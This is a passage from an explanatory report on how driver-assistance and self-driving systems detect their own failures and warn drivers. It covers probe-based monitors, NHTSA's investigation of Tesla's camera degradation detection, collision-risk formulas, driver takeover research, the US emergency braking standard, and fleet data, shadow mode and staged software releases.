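End-to-end software produces fewer intermediate results to check, so some researchers use the network's internal activity. They train a small additional model, called a probe, to estimate from this activity whether a failure is coming.

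In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) asked whether this inside information is worth having. He tested probes on LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from sensor data, and on VAD, which plans the car's path. For VAD, a failure meant that the planned path was on average too far from the reference path in the data. He then trained monitors that used only what an outsider could observe, such as the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command.

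He scored each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Driving software | Probe inside the network | Monitor using observable data |
|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| VAD | 0.868 | 0.924 |

The outside monitors did better on both tasks. Advani found the same pattern for many other definitions of a planning failure, and concludes that a successful probe doesn't show that the network's internal activity adds anything useful. The outside monitors may do well partly because paths are harder to predict at high speed, so speed alone is a good indicator of how large the error will be. A regulator or a supplier could therefore build a reasonable monitor without access to the network.

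A monitor with an AUROC of 0.924 ranks situations well but can still be a poor alarm for rare failures. If the scores for failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 38% of failures at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 8% at the 0.03% that a driver might tolerate. These figures are only a guide, because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly.

Probes are also improving. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one on the period just before a failure. It detected up to 30% more failures early than the best earlier learned method with the same false-positive rate. It also predicts the type of failure, which would be useful in a car because a blinded camera and a lost lane call for different reactions. But the probe monitors robots handling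 objects, and the 3,180 recordings the researchers released come from that work. A robot that drops a cup every few attempts produces failure data much faster than a car does.

Some newer driving models also describe their reasoning in words, which a monitor can check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes using a language model to judge whether the stated reasoning matches the planned path. A mismatch, such as a stated plan to yield to a merging van and a path that continues at full speed, indicates an error. The best version of this monitor also gave the language model information about the car's position relative to the lanes.

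This could catch a model that detects a hazard but plans badly. It is less promising for perception errors. If the model hasn't detected a stopped van, its explanation will be that the lane is clear, which matches its planned path straight ahead.

### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's cars use a more modest monitor on public roads. In mid-2021, when Tesla started to drop radar and rely only on cameras, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when something like glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver. Detecting that the cameras are impaired ought to be easier than predicting a particular error.

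NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving on. In one of them, the Tesla killed a pedestrian. At that stage, the agency was asking in general whether the system responded properly to poor visibility, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The question was now narrower, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The investigation then included nine crashes, one fatal, and the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents.

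In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes of the same kind, and in each, the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor could use a simple rule to flag a vehicle that disappears from the car's records without having left the lane, but it would have nothing to check if the car never detected the vehicle.

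Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though a crash that the update "affected" could still have happened. In March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about both the original and the updated version.

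According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a new technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this is true, it would help with low sun, but fog and dust block light before it reaches the camera, and better processing can recover only so much from the light that still gets through.

Elon Musk defended removing radar by saying that cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The argument has some merit, because a second sensor that keeps reporting phantom obstacles makes driving worse. Ford limited its cruise control's response to stationary objects for a similar reason. But Jalopnik replies that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar, so it is useful when visibility is poor. By removing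 radar, Tesla gave up an independent check on the cameras, and its degradation detection now has to judge them largely from their own output.

### What NHTSA wants to know

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla has to state each part of the lead time separately: how long the system takes to recognize a condition such as a dust cloud after it comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. Tesla also has to list the conditions that the system can't recognize.

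Several questions concern the balance between missed conditions and false alarms. The agency asks for counts of the detectors' correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and about any resulting increase in misses. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

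False alarms are a plausible reason for that change. Suppose low sun impairs the cameras for 2 hours in every 100 and causes only one dangerous error. A perfect glare detector would report a degraded state in 720 ten-second windows for that one error. Every report would be correct, but the driver would learn that usually nothing follows. A less intrusive alert is understandable, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message. If Tesla can tell mild glare from a blinded camera, it would make more sense to keep the chime for a blinded camera.

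NHTSA also suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the cameras were impaired or that they had to intervene. It asks Tesla to explain public statements including a company post that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post that said the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, so a driver who believed him would have little reason to take over in those conditions.

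The evidence against Tesla has limits because the investigation started from crashes, and an alert that worked usually leaves no crash to investigate. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars show that the system sometimes fails, but not how often. However, Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The counts the agency has asked for would settle much of this uncertainty.

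They may never become public. When the investigation was upgraded, nearly all of the 55 documents in the file were redacted or were requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those about the alerts and about reducing false detections (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). As of early December, there was no sign of a recall, a closure or a published answer. The agency can still close the case without finding a defect or seek a recall.

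### New failures and real roads

A monitor that learns from past failures is best at recognizing similar ones. Tesla's update may be an example. The company began work on it the day after reporting one fatal crash, and by its own account the update was relevant to only a third of the crashes in the file. The recordings also leave out some of the most important cases. If the car makes an error that the driver doesn't notice and that has no consequences, there is no disengagement, and the monitor learns to treat the episode as a success.

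Software updates make the problem worse. The monitor has learned to predict errors that engineers have since fixed, and there are no recordings yet of the new version's mistakes. These recordings take longer to collect when the new version fails less often.

Detectors of unfamiliar scenes avoid this difficulty, but they would probably not have helped in San Antonio, because a car in the lane of a straight, lit highway at night is not an unusual scene. A network trained to copy the Ford's behaviour would not have shown a discrepancy either, because the car was behaving as designed. Checking the car's behaviour against a rule about how people brake would have had the best chance of helping, if the sensors had detected the Honda in time.

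Most of the encouraging results also come from simulators or recordings. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) examined how well simulated tests carry over to the physical world, using a small physical car and a detailed digital copy of it. The two differed in important ways, although some results transferred, and the network's uncertainty in the simulator sometimes helped to predict what the physical car would do. A full-sized car on a wet road with a dirty lens is presumably harder to copy than a model car on an indoor track.

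Carmakers could test for these weaknesses. They could remove all examples of one kind of failure from the training data, such as those involving dust, and see whether the monitor still catches it. They could also run a monitor silently in customers' cars and count its alarms before any driver hears one. Ten thousand cars driving for an hour each would provide 3.6 million windows in a day, more than enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.03% from one of 1%. Estimating recall would take longer, because someone has to find the failures the monitor missed.

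## How does the car recognise a dangerous moment, and when should it warn the driver?

A car recognises a dangerous moment by estimating how soon it will hit something and how hard it would have to brake to avoid the collision. A warning to the driver has to come much earlier than automatic braking would. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a warning about a stopped vehicle has to come almost five seconds before impact, when many attentive drivers would not yet have started to brake. Warnings early enough to help are therefore often unnecessary, because the driver would have braked in time anyway.

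### Measuring danger

Danger in the traffic doesn't require an error in the software, since a truck can cut in front of a car that is working perfectly. The usual measure is time to collision:

**time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed**

A car travelling at 74.7 mph (33.4 metres per second) has a time to collision of three seconds when it is 100 metres from a stopped vehicle. The measure assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so it misses some obvious risks. If one car follows ten metres behind another and both are travelling at exactly 70 mph, the time to collision is infinite. Yet if the front car brakes hard, the rear car will almost certainly hit it.

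Required deceleration is the braking that would just avoid the crash. If the vehicle ahead is stationary or holds its speed:

**required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)**

For a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 74.7 mph, it rises like this:

| Time to collision | Gap | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 401 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| 5 s | 167 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 100 m | 5.6 m/s² |
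| 2 s | 67 m | 8.4 m/s² |
| 1 s | 33 m | 16.7 m/s² |

Good tyres on a dry road can slow a car at nearly 10 m/s², so at highway speed, braking that starts in the last second and a half can't prevent the crash. At 30 mph, a driver three seconds from an obstacle needs only 2.2 m/s², which is ordinary braking. A car that warned at the same time to collision everywhere would therefore warn too late on highways or too early in town.

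Crossing traffic needs another measure, because two road users can narrowly miss each other without being on a collision course. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the spot where their paths cross and the other arriving there. If a car reaches the spot 0.8 seconds after a cyclist clears it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. It can be measured only once the encounter is over, so it can't trigger a warning, but it is useful for counting near misses.

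All of these measures depend on the car detecting the right object. In the Philadelphia crash, a Hyundai Genesis had just swerved around the stopped cars when the Ford arrived. According to the NTSB, two seconds before impact the Ford's BlueCruise module was still calculating a time to collision for the Genesis, which was already in the next lane. The recorded distance and the NTSB's estimate of the Genesis's speed imply that this time was about seven seconds. The module registered the stopped Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away. Avoiding it would then have taken more than three times the braking that tyres can deliver.

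### A safe following distance

Time to collision describes what happens if everyone carries on as before. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules meant to keep an automated car from causing a crash, starts from a bad case instead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its minimum following distance is:

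**d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B**

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *u* the speed of the car ahead. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it plausibly can, at *B*. The following car has a response time *ρ* and, in the worst case, accelerates at *a* throughout that time. Then it brakes at *b* or harder.

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

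If both cars travel at 33.4 m/s, with *ρ* = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 m/s² (illustrative values), the minimum distance is 34.4 + 125.3 − 69.7 = 90 metres, a gap of 2.7 seconds. Many drivers leave a smaller gap. If the following car can also brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 43 metres. The formula is exact, but its result depends on values that somebody has to choose, and cautious values produce a gap that other drivers will keep moving into.

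The rule suits a car that brakes itself. If a supervising driver has to brake, *ρ* becomes the driver's reaction time. If that is 2.5 seconds, the minimum following distance grows to 167 metres, or five seconds of driving. Hardly anyone leaves that much room, so in ordinary traffic a driver often can't be an adequate backup for a car that fails to brake.

The rule also assumes that the car ahead can't stop faster than its brakes allow, but it can if it hits a stationary truck. If the car ahead swerves to reveal an obstacle, keeping the correct gap to that car doesn't ensure enough distance to the obstacle.

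### Learning danger from video

Human drivers also use signs of danger that these formulas leave out, such as a ball rolling into the street. In accident anticipation, engineers train a neural network to recognise such signs using dashcam clips, some of which end in an accident. For each frame, the network estimates the probability that an accident will follow, and the car warns the driver when that probability passes a threshold.

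Chan, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced a widely used set of clips in *Anticipating Accidents in Dashcam Videos*. Their network anticipated accidents about two seconds ahead, with a recall of 80% and a precision of 56%. *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (Bao, Yu and Kong, 2020) reports an average lead time of about 3.5 seconds on the same clips.

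That improvement is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. The accident in those clips comes about 4.5 seconds after the start, so a useless network that gave an alarm at the first frame of every clip would have a longer lead time than either.

*BADAS* (2025), from the dashcam company Nexar, reports that many earlier networks also react to accidents between other vehicles that don't threaten the car with the camera. Its researchers relabelled the older clips to separate these accidents from those that do threaten the car, and trained a network on up to 40,000 recordings. It outperformed a conventional forward collision warning. Nexar's 2025 public challenge scored predictions made 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds before the event, which gives an idea of the lead times researchers now use to compare such networks.

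At 30 mph, 1.5 seconds is enough for the car to stop by itself, braking at about 4.5 m/s². At 74.7 mph, stopping would require 11 m/s², more than the tyres can manage, and a driver would barely have reacted in that time. For now, this technique looks more useful for preparing the brakes in city traffic than for warning drivers on highways.

### Almost five seconds

How early a warning must come depends on the driver's reaction time and the braking that follows:

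**distance needed = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)**

This calculation uses the Mobileye rule for a stationary obstacle, but leaves out the rule's allowance for acceleration during the reaction time. At 33.4 m/s, a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds covers 83.5 metres before touching the brake. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 79.7 metres. The total is about 163 metres, which the car would cover in 4.9 seconds at its original speed. The car must therefore warn the driver at least 4.9 seconds before it would reach the stopped vehicle.

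| At 74.7 mph | Distance needed | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reacts in 1 s, dry road | 113 m | 3.4 s |
| Driver reacts in 2.5 s, dry road | 163 m | 4.9 s |
| Driver reacts in 5 s, dry road | 247 m | 7.4 s |
| Driver reacts in 2.5 s, wet road (4 m/s²) | 223 m | 6.7 s |
| Car brakes at once, dry road | 80 m | 2.4 s |

In San Antonio, the straight road left more than twice the distance needed to stop. The margin was much smaller on the curve in Philadelphia, where the NTSB calculated a sight line of at least 524 feet (160 metres). At the Ford's speed of 71 mph, stopping takes about 151 metres with a 2.5-second reaction time, so even a sober driver watching the road would have had little distance to spare. At the 45 mph speed limit, the car could have stopped in 79 metres.

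The Genesis may have hidden the stopped cars for part of that distance. The NTSB couldn't tell for how long, because the BlueCruise module had recorded only the last two seconds.

### Fast reactions and good ones

The 2.5 seconds in the example is a reasonable figure for planning, but takeover times vary widely. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

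Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over before in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. Takeover times also varied more between drivers when the average was longer.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control without an emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A long takeover time can therefore mean that a driver saw no reason to hurry. Designers still can't plan for the average, because a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for a large share of the others.

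Most of these takeover times are measured from the car's request. In a silent failure there is no request, so the driver first has to notice the problem. Experience with takeovers in a laboratory doesn't help much on an ordinary commute.

A driver can respond quickly and still crash. The Genesis driver in Philadelphia swerved in time to miss the stopped cars, but then lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. The Chevrolet driver in San Antonio faced a similar surprise and simply changed lanes. If a study had recorded only their reaction times, the two drivers might have scored about equally.

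*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a research synthesis mainly about Level 3 cars, explains that looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car are separate abilities, which drivers regain at different rates. A driver can grab the wheel before working out which lane is free. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reaction time and eyes on the road only weakly predict how well the driver controls the car.

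### Early warnings and late ones

A driver approaching the end of a queue at 74.7 mph might plan to brake at 3.5 m/s², which is firm but far from emergency braking. That driver would start braking when the queue is 4.8 seconds away, just after the 4.9-second warning would have sounded. A driver who plans to change lanes may act even later. An early warning therefore annoys drivers who have the situation under control, and they learn to ignore it, as they do with alarms about software failure.

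Waiting solves this problem, since each second shows more clearly whether the driver is going to act. But the warning loses value as the available time shrinks. A simple rule captures the balance:

**warn if p × H > (1 − p) × C**

Here *p* is the probability of a crash if nobody responds, *H* is the harm the warning is expected to prevent, and *C* is the harm a false alarm causes. As the car gets closer to an obstacle, *p* rises and *H* falls.

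The rule also explains why cars chime more readily than they brake. As an invented example, suppose a timely response prevents 500 units of harm, an unnecessary chime causes 1 unit, and unnecessary emergency braking causes 50. The car should chime once the probability of a crash exceeds 0.2%, but brake only above about 9%. Similarly, the Ford in Philadelphia issued a command for a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds but never for emergency braking, and the NTSB infers that the warning required less certainty. Nobody knows whether the warning sounded, but it would have come too late to help.

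A system that brakes for no reason puts the car behind at risk of the kind of collision it was supposed to prevent. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle in the road, sometimes coming to a complete stop in their lane. Other truckers have blamed false braking on shadows from an overpass or guardrails on a curve.

A false alarm can make the driver less likely to heed the next warning. This effect is the hardest to estimate, and it makes *C* larger than it seems on any single occasion.

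Carmakers can time warnings better by taking the driver's attention into account. An early warning may greatly help a driver who is looking at a screen but does little for one who is looking at the road, so it makes sense for the car to warn a distracted driver sooner. Euro NCAP follows the same logic when it awards points for warnings that become more sensitive during distraction. Adjusting for attention doesn't help a driver who watches the obstacle and waits for the car to brake.

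Sometimes no early warning is possible. On the Volvo test track, the obstacle appeared about three seconds ahead. Braking from 70 km/h at 7 m/s² requires the distance the car would cover in 1.4 seconds at full speed, so a driver had roughly 1.6 seconds to understand the situation and press the brake. A warning then helps only if it comes almost at once.

### Showing the driver what the car has missed

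The car can't warn the driver about a hazard it doesn't detect. *From awareness to intent*, a 2026 simulator experiment with 48 drivers, tested whether a display could help by continuously showing what the car had detected and what it planned to do.

One group drove without a display. A second saw coloured boxes projected onto the view ahead, around everything the car detected. A third saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a shaded area showing its stopping distance. The fourth group had both. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

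Every driver then met six silent failures in city traffic, in situations such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or stepping out from behind a parked car. The only clue was on the display, where the box around the pedestrian was missing or the green line ran straight through them.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures analysed, or about 85%. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over. *From awareness to intent* does report an indirect effect, in which the displays made drivers more aware of the situation, and more aware drivers took over more often. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, so those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have been more inclined to report having been aware of the pedestrian.

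The experiment had only 12 drivers per display, so it could easily have missed a moderate direct benefit. The idea remains plausible, but there is little evidence that it prevents crashes.

The results for trust are more worrying. On a scale from 0 to 91, drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher than those without a display, and drivers who saw both the path and the boxes rated it about 21 points higher. The boxes alone did not significantly increase trust. Adding the green path line to the boxes lowered awareness, possibly because it cluttered the view. A display that makes people trust a car more while it is failing may do harm, given how the trusting drivers fared on the Volvo track.

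Night had a larger effect than any display. Drivers took over less often after dark and had about 0.6 seconds less in hand when they did. (The paper contradicts itself on awareness at night: its results show lower awareness than by day, while its discussion describes higher awareness.)

Real displays would also be harder to use than the simulated ones. The experimenters scripted the missing boxes, and participants had practised with a silent failure beforehand. In a real car, boxes may flicker or skip harmless objects, so they would often be missing when it didn't matter. It is also hard to notice that something is missing, particularly for a driver who isn't expecting a hazard.

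### Predicting what the driver will do

If the car could predict that a driver was about to respond badly, it could warn earlier or prepare to brake. Predicting whether a driver will take over is fairly feasible. Sun and colleagues cite a network that classified drivers' intention, timing and quality of takeover with accuracies of 83% to 96%. But they cite another study, of the first three seconds after a takeover, in which distinguishing good control from bad was only moderately successful, scoring 64% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

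Their own model represents the driver as someone who tries to drive well but has three limitations. The simulated driver misjudges distances, and its errors grow with distance up to a range of 150 metres. It reacts more strongly to objects that appear to grow quickly, and it acts after a delay. As the real driver steers and brakes, the software keeps adjusting these limitations until the simulated driver behaves like the real one. It then runs the simulation forward to predict whether the takeover will become dangerous.

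Sun and colleagues tested this on 41 people using a vehicle connected to simulated traffic. The adjusting model predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than a version with fixed limitations. Its estimates also changed in step with measurements of the drivers' eyes, which suggests that they reflect something real about the drivers.

This test does not show how the model performs with ordinary owners in real traffic. A more basic limitation for Level 2 cars is that the model learns from the driver's actions after a takeover, so it has nothing to learn from while a driver sits still and waits for the car to brake. It might help a driver who swerves too hard, but probably not one who never reacts.

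*Driver-WM* (Chi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses synchronised video of the cabin and the road to predict how the driver's body will move over the following moments, before the driver has touched anything. It represents the body as a moving skeleton of up to 136 points. At each step it combines a continuation of the driver's current movement with the influence of the traffic outside, and it learns how much weight to give the traffic. If several cars ahead suddenly brake, for example, it might predict that the driver will lean forward and reach for the wheel.

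Chi and colleagues report robust predictions of driver posture on AIDE, a collection of recorded driving clips. The recordings can show whether a prediction was right, but not whether a car that acted on it would have avoided a crash. Posture is also an incomplete guide to readiness, since a driver can sit upright with both hands on the wheel and still misunderstand the scene.

Neither model has yet been used to predict how drivers respond to warnings based on its own predictions. Feng argues that this is a problem because prompting drivers changes the behaviour being measured. If the car asks the driver to look ahead and the driver does so, the glance may show understanding or only compliance. A question can also distract the driver from the manoeuvre.

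Feng therefore recommends testing such models with new kinds of warnings as well as new drivers, and assigning the warnings at random. Without random assignment, warnings may seem to work only because the car gave them in easier situations. Researchers should also count how often a model wrongly classifies a driver as ready. For a supervised car, that count probably matters more than average accuracy, because the car has no reason to warn a driver it has classified as ready.

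### Braking without the driver

Automatic emergency braking is the last layer of protection. It doesn't have to wait for the driver to react, so in the San Antonio example it needs 80 metres instead of 163. It can also wait until the danger is fairly certain. But it shares sensors with the rest of the car, and the systems in both Fords failed to brake.

In Philadelphia, the camera never identified a threat. The late detection of the Elantra probably came from radar, and the detection confidence was too low for the car to brake. The NTSB explains that manufacturers are reluctant to make cars brake for a stationary object that only the radar has detected, because the object may be an overpass. Ford limited its cruise control for much the same reason.

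The Mach-E had done well in safety ratings, but the tests involved much lower speeds:

| Test with a stopped car, when these Fords were built | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| US government rating, emergency braking | 25 mph |
| US government rating, collision warning | 45 mph |
| IIHS, emergency braking | 25 mph |
| Euro NCAP | 50 mph |
| *The two crashes* | *72 and 75 mph* |

The IIHS raised its maximum test speed for emergency braking to 43 mph in 2025. Ford's manual says emergency braking works up to the car's top speed but warns that darkness can reduce its performance, which leaves owners unsure what to expect. The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was likely more than these systems could handle. Emergency braking, the last layer of protection, was therefore weakest in a situation where cruise control was also designed not to react.

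### The American braking standard

A 2021 US law directed the government to set minimum requirements for emergency braking, and NHTSA issued them in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. The agency made small corrections in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). New cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a moving or stopped vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and their brakes must at least activate at up to 90 mph. The standard also covers pedestrians, in daylight and darkness, at up to about 45 mph. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

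Both BlueCruise crashes happened above 62 mph, where the standard doesn't specify how much the brakes must slow the car. With the same braking force over the same distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. A car that can only just stop in time from 62 mph would therefore hit the obstacle at about 40 mph (√(74² − 62²)) if it began braking at the same point from 74 mph.

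The NTSB's more detailed calculation gives 39 mph. The agency cites crash data in which the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. But a system that braked much later would also meet the standard, so this benefit depends on carmakers doing more than the standard requires.

The standard is due to apply to most new vehicles from 1 September 2029. An industry association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month while the government reviews the rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, so the 2029 date still stands as of early December, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency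 Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

The agency wants the delay because the technology has advanced more slowly than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also concerned, according to Land Line, that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be barred from sale. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group finds the delay especially puzzling because the government is speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles that use automatic braking themselves.

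Many automated vehicles carry more expensive sensors than an ordinary car, which weakens the comparison with them. There is also a real risk that carmakers would meet a hard requirement by making the brakes too sensitive, and NHTSA has asked for data on false braking. But the proposal would delay the whole standard. The test results support delaying the requirements at high speed and in low light, but give little reason to delay the easier ones.

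## What do cars already on the road tell manufacturers and regulators?

Manufacturers with connected cars learn a lot about moments when the driver or the car reacted to something, and much less about errors that nobody noticed. The US regulator learns mainly about crashes, and often only those the manufacturer has heard of. The software also keeps changing, so much of what manufacturers and the regulator know concerns versions that few people still use.

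### From the car to the engineers

Cars can send data to the manufacturer over a mobile connection, which is called telematics, but they can't send everything their cameras record. At an illustrative but modest rate of 5 megabytes of compressed video per second, one car would produce 18 gigabytes in an hour of driving, and a million cars driving an hour a day would produce 18 million gigabytes daily. Each car therefore keeps only the most recent data in temporary memory, continually overwrites it, and saves it when something triggers a recording.

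Manufacturers publish few details about what triggers a car to save a clip. Likely triggers are an airbag deployment, hard braking, a sudden swerve and a takeover by the driver. Engineers can also send the cars a small program that saves a clip whenever it detects a particular kind of scene, such as temporary traffic lights.

The upload usually combines a short clip with a log of what the software was doing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) suggests how detailed such a log can be. In it, NHTSA asks Tesla to use whatever data are available to reconstruct certain incidents, starting 30 seconds before the car's first traffic violation. The reconstruction should include the traffic signals the software detected, the path it planned, the alerts it gave, whether it classified the driver as attentive, and when the driver steered or braked.

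Engineers use the clips to find recurring errors, add examples to the training data and train a new version of the software. They test and release that version, then start collecting clips again.

### What an intervention means

Driver interventions are the most common signal, but most of them don't reveal a dangerous error. A driver may take over to stop for coffee, to let another driver merge, or because the car is braking later than they would. Reviewers, or software trained on their judgments, have to separate these cases from the ones that do reveal a dangerous error.

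One way to tell whether a takeover was necessary is to simulate the recorded scene from that moment with the system still driving. If the simulated car hits a cyclist, the takeover was necessary. The reliability of this result depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist reacts to a car that is no longer where it was in the recording.

A falling intervention rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the software has improved or that drivers have stopped watching. Both can happen at once, as in the earlier invented example of a system that became ten times better while its driver watched less. Suppose that drivers also take over nine times out of caution for every dangerous error:

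| In one million miles | Original system | Ten times better, driver watches less |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the driver catches | 999 | 98 |
| Takeovers out of caution | 9,000 | 900 |
| **All interventions** | **9,999** | **998** |
| **Crashes** | **1** | **2** |

Interventions fall tenfold while crashes double. Counting only the necessary interventions doesn't help, because they also fall tenfold. This makes Tesla's claimed 25-fold improvement in critical interventions with version 15 hard to interpret, particularly because that release also loosened driver monitoring.

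The other signals have gaps too:

| Signal | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Driver intervention | Errors the driver didn't notice |
| Hard braking or swerving | Cases where neither car nor driver reacted |
| Airbag deployment | Near misses, and some collisions with pedestrians |
| Owner's complaint | Anything the owner didn't notice or didn't bother to report |
| Randomly chosen clips | Most rare events, unless the sample is enormous |

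Suppose a car drives through a stop sign at an empty junction while its driver is looking at the screen. Nobody brakes and the car hits nothing, so none of the first four signals will record the error. Engineers could search for such cases by having the car save a clip whenever it detects a stop sign and doesn't stop. But if the car drove on because it never detected the sign, the search will miss the error too.

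### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new version of the software runs in customers' cars without controlling them. It receives the same camera images as the active version and computes its own steering and braking. The car records moments when the new version's output differs from the active version's, or from what a person driving manually does, and engineers check which was right.

Shadow mode exposes a new software version to real glare, roadworks and pedestrians without putting anyone at additional risk. If the active version brakes for a stopped van and the new one would have carried on, engineers can find the error before the new version is released to customers.

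The main limitation of shadow mode is that the car never goes where the new version would have taken it. Suppose the new version heads half a degree too far to the right. At 74.7 mph, that would move the car sideways by about 29 centimetres per second, or nearly 90 centimetres in three seconds. In shadow mode, the active version keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the engineers see only a persistent half-degree disagreement, which they might dismiss as a difference in style. They never find out whether the new version would have corrected itself near the edge of the lane, because it never runs with the car in that position.

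For the same reason, shadow mode can test the start of a manoeuvre but not the rest of it. If the new version would have overtaken a lorry but the active version stayed behind it, there is no recording of how the traffic would have responded, so that part has to be simulated.

Agreement between the two versions doesn't prove safety either, because versions trained on largely the same data can fail in the same situations, as the members of an ensemble can. Shadow mode also doesn't show how the supervising driver would respond to the new version. The driver doesn't know it is running, so can't get used to it, misunderstand it or start to trust it too much.

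### Releasing an update in stages

Only live use can test the new software version and the driver together, so a careful manufacturer releases it first to employees, then to a small group of customers, and then more widely if nothing alarming happens. The manufacturer can stop the release or return cars to the previous version.

This procedure is good at catching common problems. If the new version brakes for shadows once an hour, a few hundred cars will reveal that in a day. It is much worse at catching an increase in serious crashes. Suppose the old version has one serious crash per 5 million miles, and 10,000 cars try the new version for two weeks, driving 30 miles a day with the system on (all these figures are invented). They cover 4.2 million miles. If the new version is as safe as the old one, there is a 57% chance of at least one serious crash. If it is twice as dangerous, there is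 still a 19% chance of none. Whether or not a serious crash occurred, the trial would give only weak evidence about whether the new version is more dangerous.

After a full release, a million such cars would cover 30 million miles a day and have about six serious crashes at the old rate, or twelve at the doubled rate. Engineers would notice the difference within days, but by then every customer would have been exposed to the higher risk. The decision to expand a release therefore has to be based on milder events, such as hard braking and necessary interventions, as the decision to sell the system was.

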